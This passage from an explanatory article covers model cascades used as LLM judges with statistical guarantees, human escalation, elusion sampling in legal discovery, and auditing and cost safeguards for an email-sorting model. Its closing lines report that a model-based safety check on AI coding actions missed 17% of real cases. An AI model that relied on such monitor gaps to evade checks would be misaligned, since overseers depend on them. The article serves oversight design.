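Jung and colleagues tested a sequence of three models, all now old: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random sets of labelled cases. The table compares the sequence with GPT-4-turbo alone, using a threshold that met the target on the labelled cases without any safety margin.

| Task | Target agreement | Sequence: coverage | Sequence: runs that met the target | GPT-4 alone: coverage | GPT-4 alone: runs that met the target |
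|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J, a mixed benchmark | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

Without the margin, the systems met the target only about half the time, because a measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. The margin reduced coverage only slightly here, but all the systems left between a third and three-fifths of the cases unanswered. When GPT-4-turbo had to judge every pair of chatbot answers, it agreed with people 78% of the time.

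The cost saving is smaller than it first appears. GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the judgements on the chatbot answers, but the whole process cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4-turbo once per case, because it asked each model five times. With one prompt per model, the process cost about a third less than the single GPT-4-turbo calls, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

A system can also look for more information before involving a person. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it isn't confident, it searches the web and tries again, and it flags the case for human review only if it is still unsure. With a 20% limit on errors, the system accepted about 45% of one judge's verdicts on trivia questions without a search. The mail sorter could look up the customer's earlier emails in the same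 way. However, the guarantee strictly applies only to a pair of thresholds chosen in advance. Trying thousands of pairs makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this.

### How well the guarantee holds up

The guarantee failed in some later tests. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reran the method with other models and a target of 85% agreement, which at least 90% of runs should have met. On HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, only 47% of runs met the target with one sequence of models and 37% with another. The researchers then trained a small network to estimate confidence, which raised the figures to 52% and 43%, still far below 90%.

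Jin and colleagues blame the original paper's assumption that disagreement becomes rarer as confidence rises, and they show cases where it doesn't. But that alone shouldn't break the guarantee, because the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it accepted the first bad one it tested, and the chance of that is at most δ whatever the later thresholds look like. A poor measure of confidence should make the procedure stop early and answer fewer cases. Each run also measured agreement on a limited number of test cases, which would turn some near misses into failures, but probably not this many. The cause is unclear, so a shop that uses the method should check the result on fresh labelled messages.

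A weaker guarantee needs fewer labels. The judge in *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sees each pair of answers in both orders, because models often favour whichever answer comes first, and averages the two probabilities. If k of the n labelled cases above a threshold are wrong, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / n ≤ α

For a limit of 0.1%, this takes 1,000 confident answers without an error, instead of 3,000. But the limit holds only on average over many possible sets of labelled cases, so one shop's threshold may well give an error rate above it.

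In the SCOPE experiments, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 9.7% to 9.9% when the limit was 10%. The share of cases the model answered depended heavily on the task and the limit. At the 10% limit, Llama-3.1-70B answered 94% of the cases in one benchmark but 54% of those in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. At a 5% limit, it answered 7% of the MT-Bench cases.

All these guarantees assume that later cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues' method still worked when the labelled cases and the test cases contained answers from different chatbots, but larger changes can push errors above the limit, as they did for the semantic cache whose threshold never changed. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models on decisions with fixed options, such as identifying what a customer wants, after changing the inputs or the list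 of options. Thresholds meant to keep errors below 10% failed in 5 to 15 of 27 tests when confidence was the highest probability the model gave any option, and in 3 to 5 when it came from a score trained to predict errors.

### Confident mistakes

Escalation catches most errors only if the model's confidence is usually low when it is wrong. Suppose the sorter makes 200 errors a day and a clerk reviews the 2,000 messages with the lowest confidence. If those messages include 180 of the errors, 20 remain. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, they include only about 20 errors, and about 180 remain.

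The message "Please cancel my last email. I do want the order after all" would never reach the clerk, because the sorter answers "yes" with high confidence. Programs based on misread tasks also passed the threshold that Ravuri and Amarasinghe set for generated programs. Their system had to leave 63% of the tasks unanswered to reach its 2% error rate. On an easier benchmark, four wrong programs still passed, and adding one clarifying sentence to each task description fixed all four. The shop could add a similar sentence about cancelled emails to its prompt, but only after someone discovers the mistake.

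Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model has a related weakness. Saeed and colleagues cite Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that cheap decision models and the larger models used as judges tend to get the same cases wrong.

People don't always agree on the right answer either. In Jung and colleagues' chatbot data, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority's answer on the cases that the system judged, but only 82% did on those it left unanswered. The doubtful messages that the sorter passes to a clerk are therefore the ones on which two clerks are most likely to disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) adds that combining several people's labels into one hides such disagreement and often makes model judges appear to match or surpass humans. The shop could have two clerks read a sample of the escalated messages to see how often they disagree.

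### Sampling what nobody read

Lawyers have a standard way to look for errors among decisions that nobody checked. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and a large company may have millions to search. Software sets most of them aside as irrelevant, and these unread documents are called the null set. In an elusion test, a reviewer reads a random sample of the null set and counts the relevant documents to estimate elusion, the share of the null set that is relevant.

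The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), ordered such a test in a dispute over the price of a prescription drug. The drug company had agreed to search its files by keyword but objected that sampling the rest would be expensive. The court rejected the objection because the company offered no evidence for it. The sample had to be large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence:

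1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 documents

The 0.5s allow for the worst case, in which half the null set is relevant. If the reviewer finds no relevant documents in the sample, the 95% upper bound on elusion is about 0.125%, well below 2%. In a null set of a million documents, that still allows for up to about 1,250 missed relevant documents.

Another federal judge in Illinois approved a more thorough protocol for a price-fixing case about chicken. The order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), requires a party that used software to exclude documents to draw three random samples:

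- 500 documents that the review marked as relevant
- 500 that human reviewers marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software excluded and nobody read

An expert on the case then reads all 3,000 in one mixed pile, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it. The results give an estimate of recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the review found. Suppose a company has a million documents and the expert finds the following:

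| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 20,000 | 450 of 500 | 18,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 80,000 | 10 of 500 | 1,600 |
| Excluded by software | 900,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 9,000 |

Recall is 18,000 / 28,600, or 63%. The review missed more than a third of the relevant documents despite an elusion of only 1%, because relevant documents are rare and the null set is huge. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence, warns that sampling only the null set can make recall look too high. In this example, a lawyer who did so would count all 20,000 documents in the first group as relevant, ignore the 1,600 that people had missed, and calculate recall as 69%.

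Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but isn't a pass mark. The parties must also consider what the missed documents contain, since a thousand copies of a newsletter matter less than one incriminating email. According to FindLaw, a January 2023 order in another case required a company to disclose the sizes of its null set and its sample. The other side needs these counts to calculate a bound itself.

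### Auditing 100 messages a day

Suppose the sorter passes its 2,000 most doubtful messages a day to clerks and acts on the other 18,000. Each day, a program picks 100 of those 18,000 at random, and a clerk reads them without seeing the sorter's answers. After 30 days, the clerk has read 3,000 and found no errors. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among the unescalated decisions is

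3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

or 18 errors a day. If the clerk finds one error in the 3,000, the bound rises to 0.16%, or 28 a day. If the prompt or the mix of messages changes during the month, the count has to start again.

At 30 seconds a message, the audit takes 50 minutes a day, while the escalated messages take almost 17 hours. The audit doesn't cover the clerks' own mistakes. If they misread 1% of the escalated messages, that adds 20 errors a day, which is more than the bound on errors in all the messages they never see.

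The audit finds large faults quickly. If an update raised the error rate to 1%, a clerk would have a 63% chance of finding an error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Rare faults can go unnoticed for much longer. If two customers a day wrote something like "Please cancel my last email", a month of audits would have only a 28% chance of including any of those messages.

The shop can also check more closely for one kind of error. If the sorter answers "yes" to 900 of the 18,000 messages each day, a random audit includes only about 150 of these in a month, so the bound for wrong cancellations alone is 2% of 900, which is again 18 a day. If the clerk instead reads 50 "yes" and 50 "no" messages a day and finds no errors in a month, the bound for wrong cancellations falls to about 2 a day, but the bound for missed cancellations rises to 34. The change makes sense if cancelling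 an order that a customer wanted does more harm than shipping one that the customer didn't want.

### From error rate to expected loss

An error rate doesn't show how much harm the errors do. The expected loss is

decisions × failure probability × cost per failure

Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $40 on 99% of messages and $2,040 on the remaining 1%, which concern large orders. The average cost is $60. At the audit's upper bound, the expected loss is 18,000 × 0.001 × $60, or $1,080 a day.

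That calculation assumes the same error rate for large and small orders. But business customers may write longer and more complicated emails, and the audit can't rule out that all 18 errors concern large orders, in which case the loss would be $36,720 a day. The shop can instead calculate the loss separately for each kind of order and add the results, but a month of audits would include only about 30 messages about large orders.

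A simpler approach is a fixed rule that sends every message about a large order to a clerk. The clerks then have 180 more messages to read each day, which takes an hour and a half. No error by the sorter can cost more than $40 under this rule, and the expected loss is at most $720 a day however the errors are distributed.

An undo period reduces the cost further. The shop could email each customer when it cancels an order, keep the goods reserved for 24 hours, and restore the order if the customer clicks a link. A similar email before shipping would give customers whose request the sorter had missed a chance to cancel. If three-quarters of the affected customers respond, and putting each mistake right costs $2, the average cost of an error falls to

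0.25 × $40 + 0.75 × $2 = $11.50

The sorter makes as many mistakes as before, but the loss is much smaller:

| Safeguards | Daily loss if errors are spread evenly | Daily loss if all errors are of the costliest kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,080 | $36,720 |
| Large orders go to a clerk | $713 | $720 |
| The same, with an undo period | $205 | $207 |

The shop also learns of some of the sorter's high-confidence mistakes when customers click the undo link. But the number of clicks isn't an error rate, because customers who overlook the email don't click, and some who do click may have changed their minds.

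A spending limit protects against a different problem, a sudden fault that affects most messages. If an update made the sorter answer "yes" to everything, it could cancel thousands of orders before anyone noticed. Suppose the program stops after 1,200 cancellations in a day, a third more than usual, and waits for a person. At $40 each, wrong cancellations can then cost at most $48,000 a day. The limit doesn't prevent the 18 errors on an ordinary day, and a product recall could trigger it even when every request to cancel is genuine.

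The same formula shows when a message is worth escalating. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and takes 30 seconds costs the shop about 17 cents per message. If the clerk always gets the answer right, escalation pays whenever the chance of an error is higher than

$0.17 / cost per failure

This is about 0.4% for an ordinary order and 0.008% for a large one, so a single confidence threshold would send clerks too many messages about ordinary orders or too few about large ones. The model's stated confidence is also unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 0.008% from one of 0.1%, which is another reason to send every large order to a person.

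Limits and rules like these belong in ordinary code rather than a second model. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its model-based check on coding actions missed 17% of 52 real cases. A line of code that compares an order's value with a limit gives the same result every time, and an engineer can test it on both sides of the limit in a few seconds.
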